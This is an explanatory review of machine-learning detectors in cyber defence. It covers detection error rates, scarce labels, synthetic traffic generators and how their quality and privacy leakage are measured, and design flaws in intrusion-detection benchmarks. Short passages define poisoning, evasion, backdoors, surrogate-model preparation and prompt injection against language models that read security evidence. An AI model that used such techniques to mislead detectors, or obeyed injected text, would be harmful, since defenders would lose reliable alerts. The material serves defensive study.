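# Synthetic training data and attacks on detection models in AI-based cyber defence

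## How detectors learn and where an attacker can reach them

For decades, antivirus programs and network monitors recognised attacks mainly by signatures, exact patterns that analysts had drawn from known malicious files or traffic. A machine learning algorithm instead fits a statistical model to many malicious and harmless examples. The trained model, called a detector, labels a file, message, log entry or network connection as malicious or benign. Organisations use detectors against malware, phishing and network intrusions. They have also begun to pass suspicious material to large language models, which read it as text and write an assessment.

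Good figures on how common this has become are hard to find. According to a 2026 report by the email security company Mimecast, cited by the trade publication IT Brew, 55% of surveyed organisations use AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% the year before. This is a rough indication at best, because the figure comes from a security vendor and does not separate spam filters from systems that disconnect machines from the network without human involvement.

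A detector can fail because its training examples were poor or because someone interfered with it. Many of the examples used in this field are synthetic, meaning someone made them for training instead of recording them in normal use. Others may come from an attacker.

### From a file to an alert

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents, and the malware detectors the researchers trained on it. They selected the files between September 2023 and December 2024, each on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products.

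The learning algorithm works on numbers, so software first converts each file into 2,568 numbers, called features. They include the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, header entries that Windows uses when it loads a program, matches to 76 text patterns, details of the digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that can arise when a program parses the file. The software extracts these features without running the file. The verdict depends only on the features, so two files with the same features get the same verdict even if they would behave differently on a real machine. Researchers call the numbers the feature space and the actual files or traffic the problem space, and many of the later problems arise from the differences between the two.

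Each training file also needs a label. Joyce and colleagues based theirs on the antivirus products' results, which they retrieved again at least 90 days after each file first appeared, so the products had time to be updated. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a late scan and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest.

Training then builds decision trees one after another, over 500 rounds in this case, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The detector gives every file a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. Joyce and colleagues trained the detector on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12, so every test file was newer than the training files, as it would be in use. At the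 threshold that flagged 1% of the benign files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones.

Alerts usually go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. These teams use event-management platforms, which they keep current with the latest security feeds (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). An analyst looks at the alert and either dismisses it or responds, for instance by quarantining the file or disconnecting the machine. Some products respond automatically, so a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work before anyone has looked at the alert.

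A network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which looks for attacks in network traffic, differs mostly in the first steps. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how a sensor captures packets, timestamps them, and groups those that share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. The sensor summarises each group as a flow, a record of the connection's duration, packet counts, byte counts and similar statistics. It closes the record when the connection ends or has been silent for a set time, such as 30 seconds. The sensor's settings affect the data. A sensor that keeps only one packet in every N inflates the measured gaps between packets and can miss short flows entirely, and a clock that resolves only milliseconds records a gap of 100 microseconds as zero. A detector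 trained on one sensor's flows may therefore misjudge another's.

Defenders often have no choice but to accept the loss of detail. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption hides the content of most packets and privacy rules restrict its inspection, while flow records remain available despite both. The survey also notes that most detectors judge each flow by itself, although the evidence of an intrusion may be spread across many flows and several machines over a period of days.

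A language model needs no fixed list of features. The operator gives it instructions along with the log lines, email or program code to be judged, and the model writes a verdict, often with reasons. It can use details that nobody designed a feature for, and the operator does not need to assemble a labelled training set first. But the operator loses the simple control that a threshold gives, and the error rate of the written verdicts is unknown until someone measures it on labelled cases. The model also receives the instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, which allows prompt injection, where the model treats text in the evidence as an instruction.

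### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 99 of the malicious flows and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its accuracy is 99%, but its precision, the share of alerts that are malicious, is only about 1%.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
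|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of malicious items that the detector flags | 99 / 100 = 99% |
| False positive rate | share of benign items that the detector flags | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly malicious | 99 / 10,098 ≈ 1% |
| F-score (F1) | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.02 |
| Accuracy | share of all items with the right verdict | 990,000 / 1,000,000 = 99% |

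An analyst who opens the alerts in random order will look at about a hundred before finding a real attack. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

If a share *b* of all items is malicious (the base rate), and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With a base rate of one in 10,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, even perfect recall would leave precision at about 1%, because the false positive term dominates the denominator. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. The effect also occurs when malicious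 items are less rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows that with one malicious item for every 100 benign ones, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate still gives 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for this kind of problem, but warn that precision is misleading when the test data contain too many attacks. For example, half of the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, so at a 1% false positive rate about 99% of a detector's alerts are correct. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector's precision would be below 1%. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate under 0.1%.

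Yang, Iyer and Wang analysed 115 million network alerts that one operations centre logged from 2018 to 2022, nearly 80,000 a day. The centre's records show 11 successful attacks in the overlapping period, or about one for every ten million alerts. The other alerts were not necessarily all false, since many may have reported failed attempts, but the ratio gives an idea of how much an analyst has to ignore.

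### Why labelled attack data are scarce

The rarity of attacks lowers a detector's precision and also leaves it few examples to learn from. In the example network, a day of traffic contains a million flows, of which only 100 are malicious, and nobody knows in advance which ones. *DeepWeave* (2026), a paper on a detector that combines a neural network with written rules, starts from this shortage of labelled attack traffic in working systems.

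Organisations that do hold good examples rarely share them. Confidentiality strongly discourages sharing, according to *SoK* (Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova, 2022), a review of detection with few labels. Published threat reports do not fill the gap because they almost never include the evidence behind them (*A SoK for SoCs*, 2026). Similarly, the EMBER2024 team could publish numerical features, labels and code but not the original files. Even raw evidence is of limited use without interpretation. The report from a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run suspicious programs, lists thousands of file, registry and network events without marking the few that matter.

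Labelling security data also takes expert judgement. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but Apruzzese and colleagues explain that certifying a network flow as benign requires establishing that neither machine involved is compromised. Nor can all traffic from an infected machine be labelled malicious, because the machine continues to produce ordinary traffic. Phishing pages are easier to label, since an expert can usually recognise one and it is phishing wherever it appears. For malware, Apruzzese and colleagues repeat an earlier estimate that an entire company has the resources to label about 80 samples a day. Labelling the EMBER2024 training set at that rate would take 90 years.

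More labels improve accuracy. In a preliminary test in *ALPHA* (2025), the accuracy of a classifier that looked for anomalies in network logs rose from 73.80% to 95.12% when the number of expert-labelled entries grew from 500 to 5,000. That gain of 21 percentage points took ten times as much labelling work, and the test covered only one simple model on one task.

Automatic labels save human effort, and the antivirus vote in EMBER2024 is a typical way to produce them. One weakness is that some labels are wrong. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a detection system in commercial use, states that the error rate in the benign labels must stay below the system's target false positive rate. A team that wants one false alarm in 1,000 cannot train or test for it on data in which one "benign" item in 100 is malicious. That system therefore combines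 several language models, signatures and the labels that came with the data, and reserves human review for risky, novel or borderline cases. Another weakness is that antivirus products disagree on some files. EMBER2024 leaves these files out, but Arp and colleagues warn that removing uncertain items makes test data unrepresentative. The 94.48% reported for EMBER2024 therefore describes only files whose nature eventually became clear, and the figure for everything a company receives is probably lower.

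Labels also go out of date. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a detector receives, which makes what it learned less accurate. Attackers adapt, and the environment changes too. *DeepWeave* lists changes in network layout, services, normal traffic and measurement that can invalidate what a model has learned. Unlike photographs of cats from 2009, records of normal network traffic from that year would now be harmful as training data.

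The EMBER2024 results give some idea of the size of the effect. Joyce and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.997 on the regular test files, which were up to 12 weeks newer than the training data. It scored 0.899 on a test that combined the same benign files with malware from 75 families absent from the training data. Some of that drop must come from the base rate, since malware made up half of the regular test and less than 1% of the new-family test. A third test used 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. The detector scored 0.572 on it, even though malware was about twice as common as in the new-family test. Rarity cannot explain this lower score, so these files must be harder to recognise.

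Because of these problems, researchers often stage their own attacks. *A SoK for SoCs* replayed five real intrusion campaigns in a controlled network resembling a small enterprise, which produced traffic from attacks whose every step was known.

### Attacks on detectors, and failures without an attacker

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for deliberate attacks on machine learning. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

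At the training stage, an attacker may control some of the training data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Poisoning attacks happen at this stage and change the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. They are a practical concern for malware detectors because the public can upload files to the services that supply the training examples. At the deployment stage, the attacker works on the model's inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that the trained detector accepts it. An attacker may also send queries and learn from the answers. Backdoors, which are poisoned behaviours that appear only when an input carries a chosen pattern, need access at both stages.

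NIST divides attackers' goals into three categories. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, which for a detector usually means a missed attack. An availability breakdown denies people reliable use of the system. A detector that raises so many false alerts that analysts stop reading them fits this description, even if the software keeps running. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. Stealing the model can help an attacker achieve the other two goals, because the attacker can test attacks on a good copy without being observed.

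A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's structure. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the verdicts. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and NIST notes that knowing how a system computes its features matters especially in cybersecurity. For example, anyone can download the EMBER2024 feature code and 14 trained classifiers. A company's own detector may differ in many respects, but these downloads give an attacker a reasonable starting point for building a surrogate model, an imitation of the target used to prepare an attack. The white-box case is less realistic but worth testing because it shows how a detector performs against the best-informed attacker.

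The taxonomy has a separate branch for language models. It lists prompt injection through material that the model reads under all three goals, and the consequences are greater when the model has access to company documents or can take actions. NIST offers little reassurance about defences for either branch. The widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs available in cryptography, so most countermeasures rest on experiments and may fail against the next attack.

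The taxonomy expressly excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that arise without an adversary, though detectors have many of them. Arp and colleagues trained two Android malware detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malware that also came from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. Google Play's web address was among the five strongest signs of a benign app in this experiment, so the first scores had partly measured the ability to tell one app store from another. Every app was real and no attacker was involved. Poor synthetic data can cause the same kind of failure, also without an attacker.

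The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because better data collection will not stop an adversary and a hardened model can still learn the wrong patterns. Both can also occur in the same dataset. If a defender records a network's normal traffic while one machine is already compromised through an unknown flaw, the intruder's traffic enters the training data labelled as benign. Apruzzese and colleagues list this as one way careless labelling can enable poisoning.

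## How synthetic security data are made and how their quality is measured

Defenders who lack recorded attacks can create examples by staging attacks on a laboratory network or by running an algorithm that imitates data they already hold. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Network Traffic Generation*, Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues (2025) counted the papers on synthetic traffic and found the steepest growth after 2018, in methods based on deep learning. They list several advantages, including being able to produce rare attacks without disturbing a working network and to share the results without handing over users' data. Both benefits depend on the quality of the data, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

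### Staged attacks and interpolation

To make testbed data, engineers connect machines in a laboratory and write scripts that imitate ordinary users by, for example, opening web pages and sending email. They run attack tools from known machines at known times while a sensor records the packets. Software then turns the recording into flows and labels a flow malicious if it ran between the attacking machine and its target during the attack. Real operating systems produce the packets, so the packets rarely break protocol rules.

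The normal traffic is usually less realistic than the attack traffic. Scripts repeat the same actions, with more regular timing than people at work. *A Tale of Two Methods* (Schoen, Blanc and colleagues, 2024) identifies realistic legitimate traffic as hard to obtain. A detector may also learn artefacts of the laboratory instead of the attack.

A cheaper method is to interpolate between examples that already exist. The standard algorithm, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), works in feature space. It picks a record *x* from the rare class, finds the nearest neighbours of *x* within that class, chooses one of them, *n*, at random, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

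*x*_new = *x* + λ(*n* − *x*), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If one attack flow has 10 packets and 2,000 bytes and its neighbour has 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, λ = 0.5 gives a plausible flow of 15 packets and 4,000 bytes. Averaging does not work for the protocol field, which holds 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP (the two main protocols for carrying data between programs), because the halfway value of 11.5 does not correspond to any protocol. Some variants treat such fields separately.

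Even then, SMOTE can only create samples on the lines between the records it starts from. *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1.2 million records, only 5 of which show ARP spoofing, an attack in which one machine on a local network poses as another. Only ten lines connect five records, so thousands of new samples would all lie on those lines and would add no kind of spoofing missing from the original five. Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, add that SMOTE performs poorly when records have many features, which is common in security.

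### Generative models

A generative model estimates the distribution of the real data and then draws new samples from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into a record, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a record is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on a mixture of real and generated records and adjusting the generator so that its records score higher. In the original formulation, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

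min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

The generator can score well by producing a few convincing kinds of record over and over, a failure called mode collapse. Rare attacks are especially likely to disappear, because the discriminator's training data contain few real examples and it hardly penalises their absence. Kanchi and colleagues describe a GAN that compensates by using rare records more often during training and giving more weight to errors on them.

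Many GANs also fail to reproduce timing. *STAN* (2020) proposes a traffic generator and compares it with two GANs that model the relations within a flow but ignore how each flow depends on earlier ones. A port scan, for example, consists of many short connections in quick succession, so a generator that draws each flow separately can produce realistic connections without producing a scan.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each record *x* into a small region of an abstract space, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from a random point *z* in that region. Training minimises

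E[−log *p*(*x*|*z*)] + KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the record. The KL term measures how far the encoder's region *q* departs from a standard normal distribution, and it keeps the regions close together without large gaps. To generate data, the operator draws points from the normal distribution and decodes them. Neighbouring points decode to similar records, so a VAE is well suited to varying a known example. Kanchi and colleagues use this in their generator, Nimai, to produce records near a chosen real one. The same smoothness tends to pull unusual records towards common ones and make the output less varied than the original data.

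Diffusion models learn to remove noise. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward process that adds Gaussian noise to each record in many small steps until no structure remains. A neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps one by one. The NetDiffusion system applies this method to network traffic by representing up to 1,024 packets as an image in which each pixel stands for one bit.

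Within a TCP connection, each packet's sequence number should equal the previous packet's number plus the bytes that packet carried. A single wrong bit in a packet header hardly changes the generated image but breaks the connection, so NetDiffusion corrects its output after generating it. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) nevertheless found in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* that NetDiffusion often got sequence numbers wrong and mishandled the exchange of packets that opens a TCP connection. If its correction step cannot enforce a rule within a few attempts, the system keeps the faulty output.

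Language models write a table row, log entry or packet as text, one token at a time. Some write field names and values. TrafficLLM writes the hexadecimal digits of packet headers, and NetSSM, a related kind of sequence model, writes their bytes. Writing in sequence suits traffic because each new packet can depend on everything written before it. But predicting likely tokens does not guarantee that totals add up or that fields agree. TrafficLLM writes only the first packet of each flow, so its output contains no timing within a flow. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) uses language models to write structured wireless traffic, with the aim of evaluating intrusion detectors without a testbed.

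Kanchi and colleagues tried six generators on seven security tasks. Five of the generators could not train or produce data on at least one task, and the one based on a language model failed on six of the seven. Larger models are not always better. Schoen and colleagues found that Bayesian networks, which are much simpler than GANs and represent explicitly which features depend on which, were better than GANs for generating flows.

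### Comparing distributions

The usual first test compares each feature's distribution in the real and the synthetic data. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of records whose value is at most *v*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

*D* = max over *v* of |*F*_real(*v*) − *F*_syn(*v*)|.

If 30% of real flows but 45% of synthetic flows last one second or less, *D* is at least 0.15. *D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical. *Knowledge-to-Data* reports *D* for each feature, along with other measures.

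The statistic compares shares and ignores how far apart the values are. If a header field is always 64 in the real data, a generator that always writes 63 and one that always writes 255 both get *D* = 1. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution's values have to move to match the other's, is 1 for the first generator and 191 for the second. The choice of distance can therefore change how good a generator appears. In the tests by Hè and colleagues, NetDiffusion did well on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares distributions value by value, and poorly on the earth mover's distance.

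A more serious weakness appears when features depend on each other. For example, two binary features might always be equal in one type of attack, with each being 1 half the time. Real records are then (0,0) or (1,1), with equal frequency. A generator that draws the two features independently produces (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) equally often. It matches both marginal distributions exactly, but half of its samples, the (0,1) and (1,0) records, are impossible for this type of attack.

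| Check | Result for the independent generator |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, each feature | 0, a perfect score |
| Values within the permitted range | 100% of samples |
| Correlation between the features | 0, against 1 in the real data |
| Samples that break the rule "both are equal" | 50% |
| Best accuracy in telling real from generated, equal numbers of each | 75%, where guessing gives 50% |

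Generators like this are mostly used as baselines. *Flow-based Network Traffic Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes one that counts how often each value of each attribute occurs, then draws each attribute separately from those frequencies.

Checking correlations exposes the fault in this example, but it does not work in every case. Suppose that, of three binary features, either none or exactly two are 1, and the four permitted combinations are equally common. Any two of the features then look independent. A generator that draws all three independently matches each feature's distribution and every pairwise correlation, yet half its samples are again impossible. *Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (2024) reports that current metrics miss logical relations of this kind, such as a "logged in" flag that may be 1 only if the connection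 uses TCP. It proposes measuring conditional mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one feature from another once a third is known. In the three-feature case, this is one bit for the real data and zero for the generated data. However, the number of feature combinations to check grows quickly as features are added.

None of these measures accounts for the order of rows. Shuffling a real dataset leaves every statistic about single rows unchanged but destroys any pattern that runs across rows. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) addresses this for payment fraud, where the evidence often lies in the timing of transactions, their rate, or links between accounts. It adds a test of such patterns to the usual measures and reports the generator's error relative to the variation within real data. Without that comparison, a reader cannot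 tell whether the error reflects a bad generator or variation that also occurs between two real samples.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Another approach tests whether the data are useful. The evaluator trains a detector only on synthetic records, tests it on real records that the generator never received, and compares the result with that of a detector trained on real data. *Knowledge-to-Data* applies this test with three kinds of classifier, which must separate normal wireless traffic from flooding and impersonation attacks.

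A good score shows that the synthetic data preserve the differences this classifier needs for this task, but everything else about the data may be wrong. If the two-feature example had a third feature that was 1 for every attack and 0 for every benign record, a detector could score perfectly using that feature alone, even though half of the synthetic attacks would still be impossible. The score also depends on the real test data. When these come from the same laboratory recording as the generator's training data, both contain the same artefacts, and a generator scores higher by copying them.

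Some researchers therefore run the tests in a fixed order. *Bridging the Smart City Cybersecurity Data Gap Through AI-Driven Synthetic Dataset Generation* (2026), a review, describes a procedure that checks the data's statistical structure first and detection performance second, so that high accuracy cannot hide distorted data.

### Diversity, protocol rules and copying

Diversity means that the synthetic data cover the variety of the real data, including its rare kinds. Overall distances are almost useless for checking this. Omitting ARP spoofing from an otherwise perfect copy of the 1.2 million records mentioned above would change each feature's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by at most about 0.000004. The evaluator has to count each attack type, and preferably each variant, separately.

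Some quality scores reward a lack of variety. *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* accepts a set of synthetic packets if an anomaly detector flags fewer than 30% of them, and also measures each packet's distance from the average of its class. A generator that only repeated one typical packet would do very well on both measures.

Validity tests check records against explicit rules. Hè and colleagues assembled between 10 and 72 benchmark rules for each of four datasets. One rule requires that flows without TCP carry no TCP flags, and another that a UDP flow contain at least eight bytes per packet, since the UDP header alone takes up eight. They then drew 10,000 samples from each of a range of generators. More than half of the rules were each broken by several samples, and generators designed for network traffic complied no better than general-purpose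 ones.

Their own system, NetNomos, extracts rules from the data and uses a language model to discard meaningless ones. Another language model then writes the traffic while a constraint solver blocks any token that would lead to a violation. NetNomos broke no benchmark rules on three of the four datasets, but generation took about five times as long. In a related experiment on filling gaps in traffic measurements, the simpler method of discarding invalid samples and drawing again distorted the distribution, which made the model less accurate.

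Rules are also a limited test of quality, because a set of identical packets can satisfy all of them. Some rules describe a particular network instead of a protocol. Under one benchmark rule, web connections start only from inside the organisation, so an outside attack on a web server would break it. Enforcing such a rule on synthetic attacks could remove the examples most needed to train a detector. The automatic filter helps only partly. It discarded 1,150 of 1,203 learned rules on one dataset, but tests with known rules showed that it also rejects about a quarter or more of the meaningful ones.

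A generator could pass nearly every test described so far by copying its training data. *TailBooster* (2026), a paper on generating extreme values, points out that classifiers used to tell real from synthetic records cannot separate copies from originals. It also measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, and divides the average by the average distance between each real record and its closest real neighbour. A ratio of 1 or more counts as evidence against memorisation. But an average can hide copies. If a tenth of the synthetic records are exact copies, at distance 0, and the rest lie at 1.2 times the real-record average, the ratio is 1.08 and the data pass.

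Counting close matches is better but does not show how many originals were copied. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) constructs two sets of images with the same share of close matches, 59.2%, although one copies 100 training images once each and the other copies 5 images twenty times each. The paper's own measure estimates 92 and 10 copied originals, which clearly separates the two sets but doubles the smaller number. These results come from images, and the measure may not be as accurate on network data.

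### No standard test

*Flow-based Network Traffic Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* stated in 2018 that security researchers had no consensus or standard procedure for evaluating traffic generators. It therefore combined several evaluation methods, including checks based on knowledge of networks. Kumar and colleagues cite several later surveys that reach the same conclusion. One of them reviewed 27 studies and found that they mainly measured statistical distances or trained a model on real data and tested it on synthetic data, or the reverse. Schoen and colleagues proposed realism, diversity and originality as separate criteria, which at least prevents a good score on one from being taken as a good score on the others.

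"High quality" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Two papers can claim it after measuring different properties on different datasets, so readers cannot rank their generators from the published numbers. The examples above suggest a minimum set of checks: distances for single features, a test of joint structure and order, a count for each attack type, rule violations, a test on real data from another source, and a check for copies.

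### Fidelity against privacy

Copying matters most when an organisation wants to share synthetic traffic because the original is confidential. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, tested what an outsider can recover. They used five datasets and four generators: NetShare (a GAN), NetDiffusion, TrafficLLM and NetSSM. In each dataset they set aside two types of traffic, trained the generators on half of the remaining recordings and kept the other half to prepare attacks. The main experiments were deliberately hard for the attacker, who saw only the generators' output. All the generators except NetDiffusion also went through the training data only once, which limits memorisation.

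The researchers measured leaked network identifiers, such as IP addresses and device hardware addresses, in two ways. Coverage is the share of identifiers in the training data that appear in the output. Confidence is the share of identifiers in the output that come from the training data. If the training data contain 1,000 addresses and a generator produces 400, 350 of them from the training data, coverage is 35% and confidence is 87.5%. An attacker benefits when both are high, because a long list is of little use if most of it is invented.

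Under these conditions the attacker recovered up to 35% of the identifiers, and the maximum across all the study's experiments was 100%. NetSSM leaked the most, and on most datasets more than 80% of the source addresses it generated were real. Addresses that occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data were much more likely to reappear. These often belong to important servers, so the leak tends to expose the machines attackers most want to find. On some datasets NetSSM also reproduced every hardware address among the 100 busiest connections, and every link between those addresses. A test of distance to the closest record might miss these leaks, because a flow with a real address and invented packet counts may not resemble any single training record.

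Two other results need more caution. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular recording was in the training data. Tran and colleagues detected up to 88% of the training recordings at a false positive rate of at most 1%, but the attack failed completely on some combinations of generator and dataset. The non-member recordings all came from the two types of traffic set aside at the start, so the attack may have partly distinguished types of traffic instead of individual recordings. The researchers also looked for verbatim copies, defined as at least ten consecutive tokens. NetSSM and TrafficLLM produced such copies at rates of 40% or more on four of the five datasets, and NetDiffusion produced none. Some matches may be trivial, because ten tokens is a short passage in headers full of standard values, but matches were most frequent where the hardware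 and IP addresses are stored.

The study's measurements show how fidelity conflicts with privacy. The study uses the earth mover's distance to judge how well generated traffic reproduces ports, protocols and the relative frequency of addresses, where a smaller distance is better. It applies the same measure to header fields that can reveal a device's operating system, but treats a smaller distance there as a greater leak. NetSSM came closest to the real data on most of these header fields, so it was the most faithful generator in this respect and also the most revealing.

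Countermeasures reduce some leaks but can make the synthetic data less useful for training. On NetSSM, replacing or truncating the addresses before training eliminated verbatim copies, but lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic traffic by 11 percentage points when one constant replaced all addresses and by 4 or 5 points with milder methods. Consistent pseudonyms preserve the pattern of who communicates with whom, which is useful for analysis but may be confidential. Adding random noise to sensitive header fields made those fields less revealing and changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but did little to prevent verbatim copying. Tran and colleagues advise organisations to handle synthetic traffic as security-sensitive data. They consider detailed generators such as NetSSM suitable for internal use in a trusted environment, and recommend coarser generators, anonymised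 addresses and added noise for anything an organisation publishes.

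## Testbed datasets that teach the wrong signals

A generator fitted to a laboratory recording reproduces that laboratory's peculiarities, so the quality of testbed data matters both for training models and for generating more data. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, reviewed 89 public datasets and reported that most contain traffic from laboratory testbeds, which tend to oversimplify the conditions on real networks.

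The engineers who build a testbed choose the machines to attack, the tools to run, the operating systems and the connection speeds. Few of these choices have anything to do with what makes traffic malicious, but a learning algorithm uses any feature that separates the two classes. If every attack in the recording came from a Linux machine and every ordinary user had Windows, a detector could score perfectly by recognising Linux. This is called shortcut learning, and the app-store experiment by Arp and colleagues showed the same effect for Android malware. They also surveyed 30 security papers and found that this and other evaluation mistakes were widespread.

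*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, by Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of the problem in network data. They examined the recorded packets behind seven widely cited datasets with more than 65 classes of attack, then 38 papers that had used these datasets, most of them from well-regarded security conferences between 2015 and 2023.

### One web page and three features

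CIC-IDS2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains several denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a server. They all request the Apache web server's default page over a network with fixed conditions, so the server's replies are almost identical in size. 97% are within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow has this value.

LUCID is a highly cited detector for such attacks. It takes ten features from each of the first *n* packets of a flow and passes the resulting grid to a convolutional neural network, which finds local patterns in images and similar data. With *n* = 10, each flow becomes 100 numbers. Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and only three numbers per flow: total TCP size, total packet size and duration.

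| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Share of benign flows accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID, 100 numbers per flow | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.9988 | 0.9953 |
| Random forest, 3 features | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.996 |
| Random forest, 3 features, failed connections removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both detectors made most of their errors on failed connections, in which the two machines never completed the exchange that opens a TCP connection. Without these flows, the random forest made no mistakes. The failed connections helped to hide how easy the task was, because researchers would have been suspicious of a perfect score from three features but could take 0.997 as a sign that a good model had nearly solved a hard problem.

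LUCID may still be a good detector despite this comparison, since its packet-level detail may be useful where web pages, connection speeds and attack tools vary. But the experiments on CIC-IDS2017 cannot show that, and Flood and colleagues expect the same of the two related datasets on which LUCID's developers tested it.

### Six recurring flaws

Flood and colleagues call the six flaws they found "data design smells", after the programmers' term for signs of bad design in software.

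*Poor data diversity* means that an attack class repeats much the same interaction many times, usually because someone ran one tool with one configuration. The attacks on the Apache page are an example. In the reconnaissance class of UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, about 80% of the traffic uses a single protocol and varies very little.

A *highly dependent feature* separates an attack from benign traffic almost by itself but is unrelated to how the attack works. One example in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, is the initial window size, the amount of data a machine offers to receive when a connection opens. A random forest using only this feature recognised the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 contains the same attack and feature, but the one-feature random forest classified no Hulk flows correctly there.

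*Unclear ground truth* means an attack label covers traffic with no clear relation to the attack, often from background services. The TON_IoT dataset labels routine DNS requests, which translate web names into addresses, as malicious. These requests make up 55% of the working flows in its denial-of-service class.

The infiltration class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains *wrong labels*. Whole stages of the attack are labelled "benign", and several duplicated benign flows are labelled as attacks.

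*Traffic collapse* occurs when an attack fails and the victim sends back almost no traffic. Several classes, including the backdoor class of TON_IoT and the data-theft class of Bot-IoT, contain attacks on ports where no program was listening. The resulting flows are so alike that a random split puts near-copies of the training flows into the test set.

*Artificial diversity* makes a dataset seem harder than it is, because faults in the network make identical attacks look different. The failed connections in the LUCID experiment had this effect.

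To estimate how common the flaws are, Flood and colleagues devised a rough measure for each flaw and applied the measures to 68 attack classes, though a few classes were too small for some measures. They also ran four of the measures on 12 datasets from other fields, most of which were recorded in the real world. The counts below come from their published scores.

| Flaw | Measure | Network attack classes | Other datasets |
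|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | average similarity of flows within groups, where 1 means identical | at least 0.90 in 45 of 65 | 5 of 12 |
| Highly dependent features | best F1 from any single feature | at least 0.95 in 38 of 65 | 1 of 12 |
| Traffic collapse | share of near-identical pairs in the most uniform group | at least 95% in 31 of 65 | 1 of 12 |
| Wrong labels | share of flows that resemble another class more than their own | at least 50% in 8 of 67 | 1 of 12 |
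| Unclear ground truth | share of flows sent to ports of background services | over 50% in 8 of 67 | not applicable |
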